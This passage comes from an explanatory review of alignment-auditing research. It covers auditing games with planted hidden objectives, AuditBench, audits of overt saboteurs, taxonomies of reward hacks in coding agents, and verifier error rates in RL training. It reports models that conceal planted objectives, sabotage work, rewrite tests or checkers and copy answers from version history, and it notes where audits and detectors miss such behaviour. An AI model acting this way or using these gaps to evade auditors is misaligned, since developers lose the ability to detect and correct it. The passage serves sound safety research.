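Xin and Abrich both started with cases where they already knew the right answer, such as a correct number they could rewrite or a correct run they could break. With a trained model, the developer knows which objective it was supposed to learn, but nobody has a reference answer for the one it did learn. If an audit finds nothing, the report looks the same whether the model has no problem or the auditors missed one.

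To measure what audits miss, researchers plant an objective in a model and give the model to auditors who do not know the objective, an exercise called an auditing game. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a summary for general readers, explains that the researchers then have clear criteria for judging the auditors' answers. Auditing games apply the idea of a planted failure to a whole model, and each case takes so much work that the samples are small.

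### Planting an objective

A model that puts chocolate in every recipe may have learned only that habit, or it may have learned to do whatever earns a high score. We cannot tell which from its behaviour in training. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues therefore say that a model has an objective if its behaviour is consistent with pursuing that objective across many settings, including ones absent from training. The objective is hidden if the model generally does not disclose it when asked.

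In "Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives", researchers planted an objective they call reward-model sycophancy, which means doing whatever reward models supposedly score highly, even when users would not want it. They invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as preferring recipes with chocolate. They then trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, on generated news stories, paper abstracts and memos that described the errors as real. Finally, they trained it to exploit 47 of the errors and not to reveal its reason for doing so.

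Two checks suggested that the model had learned the general objective. It began to exploit the five errors that the researchers had never rewarded. It also tended to exploit a newly invented error when the prompt included an article about it, more often than when the article described the preferences of other groups, such as mathematicians. Models trained without the generated documents showed this behaviour far less.

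### Four teams and one model

Four teams audited this model in the game, which Anthropic reported in March 2025. After an open-ended investigation, each team had to explain one odd behaviour, the model's habit of ending poems with lines about the poem itself. A team succeeded if it traced the habit to errors in reward models and listed more than 90% of the 52 errors.

Three teams had the model's weights and samples of its training data. The samples included 4.5 million text sequences, about 1 in 10,000 of which contained the generated documents. Two of these teams could also use sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activations into "features" that researchers interpret from the text that activates them most. The fourth team, from outside Anthropic, could only send prompts to the model.

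| Team | Access | Found the objective | Total hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, data, sparse autoencoders | Yes | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, data, sparse autoencoders | Yes | 31 |
| 3 | Weights (not used) and data | Yes | 10 |
| 4 | Prompts only | No | More than 70 |

Teams 1 and 2 began as one team. One member found the documents in 90 minutes, before most of the others were awake, and the organisers split the team so that the rest could continue. Under the original plan, two of three teams would have succeeded. Even if the four teams were independent, the 95% interval for the success rate would run from 30% to 95%, and it would apply only to this model.

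All three successful teams found the generated documents in the training data. Some clues were accidental results of the set-up. Team 3 first found the documents by searching for an invented person's name that the text generator had used repeatedly. Marks and colleagues think the team would have succeeded anyway, because it was about to search for "reward model".

Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the planted behaviours. It did not know to ask about the fictional Oxford study that supposedly discovered the errors. When asked directly about that study, the model described it and listed all 52 errors, including those the team had missed.

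In the auditing game, three teams found the one planted objective with the help of training documents that described it, and the only team without those documents missed it. The game therefore doesn't measure how often audits miss objectives that the training data never describes.

### What eight techniques could and could not show

Marks and colleagues then compared eight auditing techniques on the same model. Because they already knew its hidden objective, they could test whether a technique turned up evidence of it, but they had to guess whether an auditor who didn't know the objective would have used the technique in the same way.

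| Technique | What it showed | What it could not show |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the training data for keywords | "AI model" and similar terms led to the documents | That an auditor would think of those terms; most searches for a specific error failed |
| Searching the data by meaning | The prompt that Team 1 used ranked one of the documents 20th | Why the model behaved oddly, if the auditor had only examples of the behaviour |
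| Writing the opening words of the model's answer | With one opening, 16% of answers described specific planted behaviours | That it will work on models that are better at withholding information |
| Having the model write as someone other than the assistant | 11.4% of plain-text continuations revealed key information, as did 1.2% of conversations in which the model also wrote the user's part | That it works when the training data does not state the information |
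| Inspecting features active on a chosen prompt | It found features about reward-model errors, even from examples of the behaviour alone | That a blind auditor would choose a suitable prompt |
| Finding features that cause a behaviour | Features about reward-model errors ranked highly for both rewarded and unrewarded behaviours | That the same unusual settings would work on another model |
| Inspecting features at the marker that opens the assistant's turn | Of 83 features active there on over 90% of ordinary questions, two concerned reward-model errors | That the idea was sound in advance; the researchers thought of it after seeing one of the features |
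| Adding random noise to the activations | The model disclosed slightly more | Much on its own; the rate stayed below 1% at every noise level |

The generated documents helped the fourth technique. Even when the researchers gave the model an empty prompt, 2.4% of the texts it produced revealed information about the errors. They doubt this would happen with a realistic objective.

The result for features also needed correcting. Anthropic's researchers first took Team 1's success as evidence that sparse autoencoders could extract information the model withheld. They later found the same documents by searching the training data by meaning, using a small, unrelated model and the same prompt. That search doesn't use the audited model, so it can't have extracted anything from it.

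Features did help where searching the data failed. In Anthropic's example, a search using an omelette recipe that contains chocolate turns up only other recipes, but the features active while the model writes that recipe include some about errors in reward models.

### Agents as auditors

The four teams spent more than 110 hours on one model, and nobody can play the same game twice. In July 2025 Anthropic published *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, in which language models take the place of human auditors and can start afresh as often as needed. The researchers tested three agents on models with planted behaviours:

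- An investigator played the game that the four teams had played, using chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. It succeeded in 13% of attempts. When the researchers ran many investigators in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the rate rose to 42%.
- An evaluation agent built a test for a behaviour that a researcher had named. In 88% of runs, the test distinguished models that had the behaviour from models that did not.
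- A red-teaming agent held hundreds of conversations with a model to look for any concerning behaviour. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many transcripts it produced.

The researcher told the agent what to test for, so the 88% does not measure how often an agent finds a hidden problem. The agent's failures were also concentrated in a few subtle or rare behaviours, which the average does not show. The 7 out of 10 is closer to a catch rate for unknown problems, but its 95% confidence interval is 40% to 89%.

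If attempts failed independently, at least one of ten would succeed about 75% of the time. The actual rate was 42%, which suggests that investigators tended to fail in the same way, or that the combining step lost some correct findings. Anthropic reports that single investigators often fixated on early hypotheses.

Anthropic also states three broader limits. The researchers used the same game to develop and test the investigator, so the result may not carry over to other models. The planted behaviours may not be typical of real ones. Agents sometimes fail where a person would not, for example by losing track during a long investigation, so they are imperfect substitutes for human auditors.

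A report could describe the investigator's result this way: "Even with many runs combined, the agent missed the planted objective in 58% of attempts, on a test that its developers had also used to build the agent."

### AuditBench

Both of these studies had few test cases. *AuditBench* has 56 models, all based on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Each one has one of 14 planted behaviours:

- In ordinary conversation, models flatter the user, promote themselves, encourage emotional attachment, become more and more excitable, agree with users who are wrong, or defend the dignity of inanimate objects.
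- On particular topics, they withhold information that could be used to harm animals, criticise AI regulation, favour Russia's interests, or invent citations about AI safety.
- In particular situations, they write code that only passes the tests, put loopholes into reward functions, hide messages about AI welfare in synthetic data, or give Anthropic researchers nothing but praise.

The researchers planted each behaviour by training a model either on conversations that demonstrate it or on documents that describe it. They then trained each model not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method. The 14 behaviours, two planting methods and two methods against confession give the 56 models. According to the March 2026 summary of *AuditBench*, models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts before the training against confession and on about 2% after the stronger method.

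The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model being audited, and in most configurations it had one extra tool. It ended each run by listing ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any matched the planted behaviour. The researchers ran the agent 16 times per model for each tool, or 896 runs per tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
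|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a second model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| Generating the user's messages, with a second model writing many prompts | 53.2% |
| Writing the opening of the answer, with a second model writing many prompts | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the second model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

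Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is an open-source tool in which AI agents test a model's behaviour across many scenarios. Giving the auditor Petri's transcripts changed which behaviours it missed. With chat alone, the auditor found the animal welfare behaviour in 60 of 64 runs and the habit of agreeing with mistaken users in 17. With Petri's transcripts, it found the first in 37 runs and the second in 41. Petri's default scenarios mostly concern serious sabotage, so they did not suit many of the planted behaviours.

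The best tool's 58.0% success rate is an average over very different models. On models trained on documents, it succeeded in 86.6% of runs after the milder training against confession and 82.6% after the stronger. Because the four groups are equal in size, its average on models trained on conversations must have been about 31%. It therefore failed in about 15% of runs when the behaviour was planted through documents and about 69% when it was planted through conversations.

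Across all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group and 22.2% on the hardest. The hardest group had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession. On that group, nine of the 12 extra tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Some tools produced good evidence that the agent did not use. In two-thirds of the runs where the text-completion tool was available, the agent never called it. Models altered to be more honest often admitted to faults they did not have, which sent the agent after false leads. In one case, features pointed to competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic coding questions and never discovered that the model was writing code only to pass the tests. Testing a tool in isolation can therefore overstate what an audit with that tool will find.

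The scoring also makes the task easier than a real audit. A run counts as a success if one of ten guesses is right, but a developer would still have to work out which guess to believe. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the results give no false-alarm rate for clean models.

In the first version, many of the planted models with the stronger training against confession sometimes went on to write the user's next message. The researchers traced this unintended fault to errors in about 11% of the training pairs, retrained the models and repeated the experiments.

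With its best tool, the auditing agent included the planted behaviour among ten guesses in 58% of runs. The rate ranged from about 31% to 85%, depending on how the researchers had planted the behaviour.

### Three overt saboteurs

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They started with a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had extra knowledge of Anthropic's internal work and trained three copies to sabotage that work, for example by deleting files or breaking code. They did not train the copies to evade the audit. Two benign models served as comparisons.

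An automated agent based on Petri generated about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 short scenario descriptions. Sam Bowman, who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which of the five models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for the benign models.

On its own, the agent clearly identified only the most destructive saboteur. For the other two, its summary report did not mention sabotage, and their average scores were no worse than those of the benign models. Yet the agent had nearly always flagged the evidence correctly in its summaries and scores of individual transcripts. Bowman found it by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

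Averaging can hide this kind of evidence. Suppose a tool rates 2,000 transcripts from 1 to 10 and most receive about 2. If ten of them contain blatant sabotage and receive 10, the average rises by only 0.04. A benign model that is slightly more erratic throughout could easily have a higher average than the sabotaging model.

The benign models in the test were erratic, more so than the public version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Treutlein and colleagues say the agent would have caught all three saboteurs if it had compared them with the public version, because the saboteurs scored much worse. The agent's result therefore depends on the comparison models as well as the saboteurs.

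An auditor could summarize this result by writing, "A person who read individual transcripts identified three models that sabotaged openly, and the automated report identified one of them. The test included no model trained to conceal sabotage."

### Whether planted objectives resemble real ones

These miss rates are useful to a developer only if a planted objective is about as hard to find as one that arises in ordinary training. There are reasons to expect planted objectives to be easier to find. Marks and colleagues point out that real objectives probably emerge from a mixture of training data and may never be stated there. The models in AuditBench had only narrow additional training, which Minder and colleagues found changes a small, interpretable part of a model's internal representations. A planted objective also has a short description that a grader can match, while a real one may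 be vague or conflict with others.

Other features of these tests make the planted objective harder to find. The game and AuditBench use models deliberately trained not to disclose the planted behaviour, and ordinary training may not have that effect. In the saboteur test, the benign models behaved erratically, so the saboteurs stood out less than they would have beside a public model.

AuditBench gives the clearest evidence of how much an audit's success depends on the way a behaviour was planted. With the same 14 behaviours, base model and auditor, the best tool succeeded about 85% of the time with one planting method and 31% with the other. Behaviours can also arise from ordinary training, and the results don't show which method that resembles more, or whether the tool's success rate would fall between the two.

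Real audits find behaviours that nobody planted. Anthropic's red-teaming agent found several, which the company described in the Claude 4 system card. But auditors can't calculate a miss rate from these discoveries, because nobody knows how many other behaviours the agent overlooked. Auditors know the total when objectives are planted, but planted objectives may be less realistic than natural ones.

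Khalifa and colleagues trained models that learned to rewrite the program that checked their puzzles. A similar model would be a useful compromise for testing audits. Auditors who had not been told about the behaviour could examine the model, and the researchers could count how often they missed it. The behaviour would come partly from a reward, as real hacking does, with no document describing it. The environment would still be artificial, and the researchers would need further tests, like those of Marks and colleagues, to tell whether the model had learned a general objective or just one trick.

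### From overt to concealed sabotage

The audit in the saboteur test caught all three saboteurs. Even for overt saboteurs, though, the 95% interval for its miss rate extends to 3.84 / (3 + 3.84), or 56%, by the formula used earlier for zero errors.

The test sets no limit on how often an audit would miss a concealed saboteur, because the audit relied on evidence that such a model might not produce. Bowman found destructive actions and explicit statements of intent in the transcripts. Treutlein and colleagues note that sabotage disguised as honest mistakes would be much harder to catch, since an auditor might have to compare average performance across many tasks, which they have not seen their agents do well. A model that recognises a test and behaves well during it could also pass.

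Routine testing makes the problem worse because it removes the easy cases before the audit begins. Suppose that 100 flawed models include 90 overt saboteurs and 10 concealed ones, and that an audit catches every overt saboteur and two of the concealed ones, or 92% of the total. If routine tests have already removed 80 of the overt saboteurs, 10 of each kind remain, and the same audit catches 12 of those 20, or 60%.

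Treutlein and colleagues suggest that future work train saboteurs that hide their misalignment. That would begin to fill the gap, but a few such saboteurs would not be enough. An audit would have to catch 35 different ones without a miss to bring the upper end of the interval for the miss rate below 10%. Even then, that limit would apply only to saboteurs that conceal their behaviour in the ways the researchers had thought to train.

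## Whether one taxonomy of failures can serve many tools

Every miss rate depends on someone's list of failures. Xin sorted rewritten answers into 14 classes, and *AuditBench* has 14 planted behaviours, but the two lists share no entries. A developer who uses both kinds of tool cannot combine the results or tell which failures neither covers.

A shared taxonomy is a set of named failure categories that many toolmakers use. It would let a developer compare two detectors' published catch rates for a category such as "rewrites the tests", and see which categories have no published rate for either detector. MITRE's coverage files depend on a shared list of this kind, because vendors can only declare coverage of weaknesses that have an agreed name.

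The opposing view is that failures are too particular to each tool for one taxonomy to cover them all. Ammanamanchi and colleagues' list of faults in Lean statements includes subtraction that stops at zero, which is irrelevant to someone testing a chatbot's reward model. Even verifiers differ greatly from one another. Gupta and Joshi describe a growing set of rewards with no trusted answer key, such as one that rewards a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. The category "wrong answer key" cannot apply to these rewards.

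### How researchers build a taxonomy

The usual method has six steps:

1. Collect failures, with evidence that each one really is a failure.
2. Group similar failures, by reading them or with clustering software.
3. Write a definition and an example for each group.
4. Have two or more people sort the same cases independently, and measure how often they agree.
5. Keep a residual category, often called "other", for cases that fit nowhere else.
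6. Number each version and record the changes, because a category may not mean the same thing in the next version.

Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

where p is the share of cases on which two people agree and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. If three categories are equally common, c is about 33%, so 80% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70. If there are two categories and one contains 90% of the cases, c is about 82%, and even 90% agreement gives only 0.44.

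Judges can agree about which cases are suspicious even when they categorize them differently. *Incident-Arena* (2026), a set of tasks for AI agents, compared several language models as judges of reward hacking. Their choices of the most suspicious runs matched more closely than their category labels. A developer who only needs to decide which runs to read first may therefore not need categories.

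The share of misses left in "other" shows how well a taxonomy fits a new tool. Suppose researchers build categories from one detector's misses and leave 2% of those misses in "other". If 30% of a second detector's misses end up there, the categories do not suit the second detector.

### 53,447 wrong credits

The best evidence that failure categories carry over from one tool to another comes from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026). Open-ended questions in medicine and science have no answer key, so developers give each question a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as "lists at least three symptoms". A language model, the verifier, decides which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

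The researchers trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in medicine and in science, once with a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) in each subject. A panel of three leading models graded the same responses, but its grades did not affect training. The weak verifier disagreed with the panel's majority on 17% of criteria in medicine and 24% in science, and the strong one disagreed on 8% in both. The four runs produced 53,447 wrong credits, which are criteria that the verifier newly accepted and all three panel members rejected.

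For each case, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the explanations from both sides, then wrote one sentence on why the verifier failed. The researchers clustered these sentences into three parent categories with two subcategories each. A smaller model then sorted every case into these categories or "other".

| Parent category | What the verifier did | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Partial compound (36.0%) | Accepted one of two required elements | 32.9% |
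| | Accepted fewer items than the criterion required | 3.1% |
| Implicit as explicit (34.6%) | Inferred a claim that the response never made | 17.9% |
| | Accepted a claim without the required reason or qualifier | 16.6% |
| Imprecise verification (29.4%) | Accepted a related but different concept | 8.3% |
| | Checked only that the response was on the right topic | 21.1% |

The weak verifier gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but the proportion of errors in each category was nearly identical. These proportions also barely changed between subjects or during training, although the number of errors did. In medicine, the share of newly accepted criteria that the panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% with the weak verifier and stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the categories reflect basic limits of checking responses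 against rubrics, not the blind spots of a particular model. If so, a developer who switches to a better verifier can keep the same test cases and expect fewer failures of each kind.

The method may have produced some of this similarity. GPT-5.4 had instructions to leave out the topic and describe only the logical structure of each failure. If one verifier mostly failed on drug doses and the other on diagnoses, that difference would have disappeared before clustering. Both verifiers are also language models that used the same grading instructions, so the result provides little evidence about tools of other designs.

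Two of the six steps are also incomplete. The paper doesn't report how often people sorting the same cases agreed, and some categories look hard to tell apart. For instance, it attributes its published examples of both "inferred a claim" and "accepted a related concept" to the verifier accepting "broad plausibility". The paper also doesn't give the size of the "other" category. The three parent shares add up to 100%, so that category was either empty or left out.

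The mathematics verifiers had no such common pattern. Two that Xin tested failed in opposite ways, one by crashing and the other by rejecting. Stray whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of one verifier's failures but 17.5% of another's.

These results are compatible, because a category can describe either the case a tool gets wrong or the cause of the error. "An answer followed by a full stop" describes a case, which a tester can give to any answer checker. "Crashes while parsing" describes a cause, which may not exist in a tool that works differently. Testers can therefore use the same categories of cases for every tool that accepts the same inputs, although they still have to measure each tool's error rates. Categories of causes carry over only between tools of similar design, such as two language models with the same instructions.

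Whether a category applies to several tools also depends on how specific it is. *HARVE* (2026) lists ways to fool reward models, several of them specific to legal writing, such as adding empty Latin maxims or reversing the burden of proof. These would not help someone who tests coding agents. But another entry, leaving out part of a legal test, resembles the most common failure in the rubric study, where the verifier accepted one of two required elements as sufficient. A more general category, omitting a required element, would cover both, though a tester would still need the legal version to write a test case.

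### Hacks of meaning

The most detailed taxonomy of reward hacks covers coding agents. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) sorts 54 kinds of hack into four families: exploiting the test suite, degrading the quality of the solution, exploiting the context (for example by searching online for the answer), and interfering with the machine that runs the code.

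To build the TRACE benchmark, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write long transcripts in which an agent commits a given kind of hack, along with clean ones. Three software engineers reviewed them, and the final set has 517 transcripts, 249 of them clean. The reported kappa was 0.78 for whether a transcript contained a hack and 0.82 for which kind. The reviewers rejected more transcripts in subjective categories, such as code written to game a complexity measure, so review improves the labels but also removes some of the cases that are hardest to classify.

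Deshpande and colleagues tested six language models as detectors. The best, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it judged one transcript at a time and 63% when it could compare several. Both misses and false alarms lower this score, so it isn't the share of hacks caught.

The study compared two groups of hacks. Syntactic hacks exploit the mechanics of the evaluation, for example by deleting a failing test. Semantic hacks meet the wording of a requirement but defeat its purpose, for example by flooding code with comments to make it look well documented. When a detector had correctly flagged a transcript, another model checked whether the detector's description matched the right category. The match scores were between 0.6 and 0.95 for syntactic categories and between 0 and 0.4 for semantic ones.

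The researchers conclude that models struggle more to detect semantic hacks. The match score supports this only indirectly, because it measures whether a detector understood the hacks it flagged and leaves out those it missed. Some of the gap may also come from disagreement about what counts as a hack. The detectors often treated badly structured code as poor engineering rather than a hack, and a human reader might do the same for some of the 54 kinds, such as unexplained numbers in the code. Detectors also often took the user's acceptance of the work in the transcript as proof that nothing was wrong, which is harder to excuse.

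Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Wrench*, found a similar pattern in a different collection of hacks. They rewrote the agents' reasoning to remove open mentions of hacking and had GPT-5.4 judge the runs again. Detection fell most for two categories:

- Algorithmic simplification, where the agent uses a trivially simple method that happens to pass.
- Constraint loopholes, where the agent keeps to the letter of the task but not its intent.

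Detection falls most in these categories when the agent does not admit what it is doing. The paper gives the size of each fall but not the detection rate for each category, so these may not be the categories with the lowest rates overall.

### Fitting eleven datasets into one scheme

Quan and colleagues built RH-Detect by translating the labels of eleven public datasets (92,761 rows) into six categories: output style gaming, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), evaluation gaming, environment exploitation, reward tampering and deception. The shared categories let them run the same detectors on examples from many research groups and compare the results.

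The researchers also added *Terminal Wrench* and another dataset after finishing their experiments. These required new subcategories, such as "keyword stuffing", but the scheme's six main categories were enough. This is some evidence that broad categories carry over to new datasets, though the broader a category is, the less a new dataset can test it.

The translation also loses information.

| Original label | In RH-Detect | What is lost |
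|---|---|---|
| Three of TRACE's four families | Evaluation gaming | The difference between rewriting a test, padding code and looking up the answer |
| Several labels on one run, in METR's dataset MALT | The first that applies, in a fixed order starting with sabotage | The other labels |
| Serious exploits and minor hacks, in *Terminal Wrench* | Hack | How serious the hack was |

The first row groups syntactic and semantic hacks under evaluation gaming, which removes the contrast TRACE was built to show. Good results on one can then hide poor results on the other. Evaluation gaming also includes the two categories that lost most in *Terminal Wrench*.

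The same hack can also be put in different categories. RH-Detect's definition of environment exploitation includes altering timeout settings, but TRACE lists longer timeouts under test modification, and the translation rule assigns all test modification to evaluation gaming. Padding code with comments also becomes evaluation gaming, although RH-Detect has a separate category for exploiting surface features such as length. A low count in one category may therefore mean only that its cases were assigned to another.

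In the published results, accuracy varies more by dataset than by category. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite classified between 91.7% and 99.7% of cases correctly in every category except environment exploitation, which had very few cases. Its accuracy was 82.5% on MALT and TRACE, the two datasets of agents at work, and 95.9% on the other four datasets. Someone who monitors agents would overestimate the model's accuracy if they looked only at the category figures.

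The labels also vary in reliability. People checked the labels in TRACE and MALT, a language model checked those in another dataset, and those in a dataset of 1,605 examples had no separate check. Quan and colleagues acknowledge that careless labels may make a dataset look harder for detectors than it is.

### How developers and auditors use the categories

A developer can use error rates by category to combine tools that fail on different cases. In Xin's results, the string normaliser rejected 4.4% of correct answers with stray whitespace or punctuation and all correct answers with unreduced fractions. Math-Verify with LaTeX extraction rejected 37.2% of the answers with stray whitespace or punctuation and none of those with unreduced fractions. A developer who accepts an answer when either tool does would therefore wrongly reject at most 4.4% in the first category and none in the second.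 The pair would still reject 37.5% of correct answers that are sets, because the normaliser accepts none of them, so the developer needs a third tool for sets. The pair also passes every wrong answer that either tool passes, although neither accepted an off-by-one answer in Xin's test.

A shared taxonomy can help show which tools are worth combining only if its categories contain enough cases. RH-Detect has only 43 environment exploitation cases. GPT-5 Nano was right on 79% of them (95% interval 65% to 89%) and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite on 67% (53% to 80%). The difference could easily be luck, so it is weak evidence that combining the two would help.

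Developers can also turn each category into a regression test, a fixed set of cases that they rerun after every change to the tool. This helps catch old faults that return, as some did in the Android analysers. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) describes a way to find new cases. The tester generates many outputs and runs each one through the current verifier and a stricter version. An output that passes the first and fails the second is a candidate exploit. The stricter verifier can also be wrong, so this method misses outputs that wrongly pass both.

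Auditors can arrange the categories in a grid, with a row for each kind of failure and a column for each tool or setting. An empty cell marks a combination that nobody has tested. RH-Detect has only multiple-choice examples of sycophancy, so the cell for sycophancy in free-form responses is empty.

Filling such a cell from its neighbour is risky, as another result in the same paper shows. The researchers trained a small model to detect hacks in the multiple-choice questions and measured its AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random hack above a random clean example. The AUROC was 0.999 on multiple-choice questions but 0.492 on free-form responses, which is no better than guessing.

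The grid also shows where more testing is worthwhile. For Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the interval for environment exploitation is 27 points wide, and another 100 cases would narrow it to about 15 points if the accuracy stayed the same. The interval for output style gaming, which has 2,261 cases, is less than 2 points wide, and 100 more cases would hardly change it.

### When a category is missing

If the taxonomy omits a category of failure, developers write no regression test for it and have no reason to look for a tool that covers it. An auditor's grid also has no row for that category, so the grid can look complete when every cell is filled.

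The rubric study's categories, for example, cover mistakes that a verifier makes in applying a rubric, and the strong verifier did well by that measure. But a rubric can also leave out something important. About 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded responses for including something, and under 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. After a model was trained in medicine with the strong verifier, judges who used the rubric preferred its response on 85.8% of prompts, while the same kind of judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model's on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and far more long-winded. Testing within the six subcategories would not have revealed this, because the verifier was applying the rubric correctly.

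Detectors have the same problem. Some agents on SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, copied the correct fix from the project's version history. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) showed one such action to Claude Opus 4.6, which called it "a routine investigation step". The model recognised the exploit only after reading a report that described it.

Zhong and colleagues built a tool to find hacks without a list of categories. A language model summarises each action from several groups of runs, for example from different models on the same benchmark, leaving out task details. The tool then places similar summaries close together on a map and highlights areas where one group appears much more often than the others. A person looks at a few actions from each area and decides whether they are a problem.

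On Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code that has been removed from a project, the map showed a cluster of actions in which the model MiniMax-M2.5 read the project's history and copied the original code. After the benchmark's maintainers removed the history, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and the scores of four other models fell by about 12 points each. No taxonomy had included this failure, which had misled readers of the benchmark's results until then. The review took less than ten minutes and no more than 12 actions.

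*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) proposes another way to search for loopholes, which is to measure how much reasoning a model needs to reach its answer and group the runs by this score. This can expose a loophole that nobody had described.

A failure found in this way can become a new category, which leaves an untested cell for every tool tested under the old taxonomy. When Zhong and colleagues added descriptions of newly found behaviours to the instructions of weaker judges, the judges' AUROC rose by up to 0.065 on a benchmark of impossible coding tasks. The search will still miss some hacks, because the map highlights differences between groups, and a trick that all the models used equally often would not stand out.

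## Whether a stated limit holds once a model is trained against the tool

Toolmakers usually measure error rates on a fixed set of outputs. Xin, for example, tested four verifiers on the same 31,266 rewritten answers. But training a model against a verifier changes the outputs, because the model learns to produce more of whatever the verifier accepts. A verifier that wrongly accepted 2% of incorrect answers before training may accept a much larger share a few hundred training steps later, even though the verifier is the same.

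Researchers disagree about how much verifier errors matter in training. Gupta and Joshi, who surveyed 58 studies of these errors, cite work by Plesner and colleagues concluding that an imperfect verifier is good enough for training. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of training questions, and Qwen2.5-7B's score on 500 mathematics problems still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% when the rewards were correct. Other researchers found serious damage. Zhu and Kang called noisy data "destructive", and Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained a model that ended up getting almost every answer wrong.

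Gupta and Joshi argue that these results are mostly compatible, because the researchers studied different errors. Plesner, Lv and their colleagues reversed rewards at random. Zhu and Kang replaced correct answers in the key with wrong answers the model tended to give, which lowered accuracy by between 1.5 points (with 10% of the key wrong) and 9.8 points (with all of it wrong). Egashira and colleagues added errors that a model could learn to trigger.

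### How random errors weaken training

In the usual training method, the model writes several answers to each question and the verifier gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. Training then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

Let a be the verifier's wrong-accept rate and b its wrong-reject rate, and suppose that its errors are random. A correct answer then earns 1 − b on average, and an incorrect answer earns a. The difference between them is

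J = 1 − a − b

which statisticians call Youden's index. If a share s of the group's answers is correct, the group's average reward is

s(1 − b) + (1 − s)a = a + sJ

Subtracting this average from each type of answer gives

- correct answers: (1 − b) − (a + sJ) = J(1 − s)
- incorrect answers: a − (a + sJ) = −Js

With a perfect verifier, J is 1 and the two results are 1 − s and −s. Random errors therefore multiply the whole training signal by J.

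For example, if a verifier wrongly accepts 10% of incorrect answers and wrongly rejects 30% of correct ones, J is 0.6. If two of eight answers are correct, a correct answer gets an average reward of 0.7, an incorrect one gets 0.1, and the group's average is 0.25. Correct answers are then 0.45 above the group's average and incorrect ones 0.15 below it. With a perfect verifier the gaps would be 0.75 and 0.25, so the errors cut both gaps to 60% of their size. Many training methods also divide by the spread of rewards in the group, which rescales the gaps again.

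In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) predict that over a whole training run, a model improves if J is positive, drifts if J is zero and gets worse if J is negative. A smaller positive J only slows the improvement, so a verifier with a J of 0.5 would need about twice as many steps as a perfect one to reach the same accuracy.

They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on about 10,000 Python problems with random errors at fixed rates. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems on the first attempt. The results after training are averages of five runs.

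| J | Wrong-accept rate | Wrong-reject rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The sign of J predicted the direction of change in every case. Rad and colleagues stopped after 1,410 steps, when the models were still well apart, so the experiment does not show that a model trained with errors eventually catches up.

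The two verifiers with a J of 0.3 also led to different results, perhaps partly because rewards are divided by their spread. At the start of training, the verifier with only wrong accepts passes about 74% of answers, and the one with only wrong rejects passes about 4%. Rewards vary less in the second case, so dividing by the spread makes the signal about 2.3 times as strong. This figure assumes very large groups and equally difficult problems. With eight answers per group, the verifier with only wrong rejects would reject every answer in about 73% of groups, and the model would learn nothing from those groups.

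Even for random errors, J does not always predict the outcome. Lv and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30% of rewards, although J was 0.4. El Mansouri and colleagues saw losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points from random errors, depending on the model. Gupta and Joshi attribute part of this to the training set-up, which penalized moving too far from the original model. Rad and colleagues' own analysis shows that a model trained with such a penalty settles below full accuracy, at a level that depends on J, so longer training would not close the gap.

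### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

J is an average, so it does not show which answers a verifier gets wrong. Suppose two verifiers accept every correct answer and 10% of incorrect ones, so J is 0.9 for both. One accepts incorrect answers at random, while the other accepts every answer that contains a certain phrase, which appears in 10% of the model's incorrect answers.

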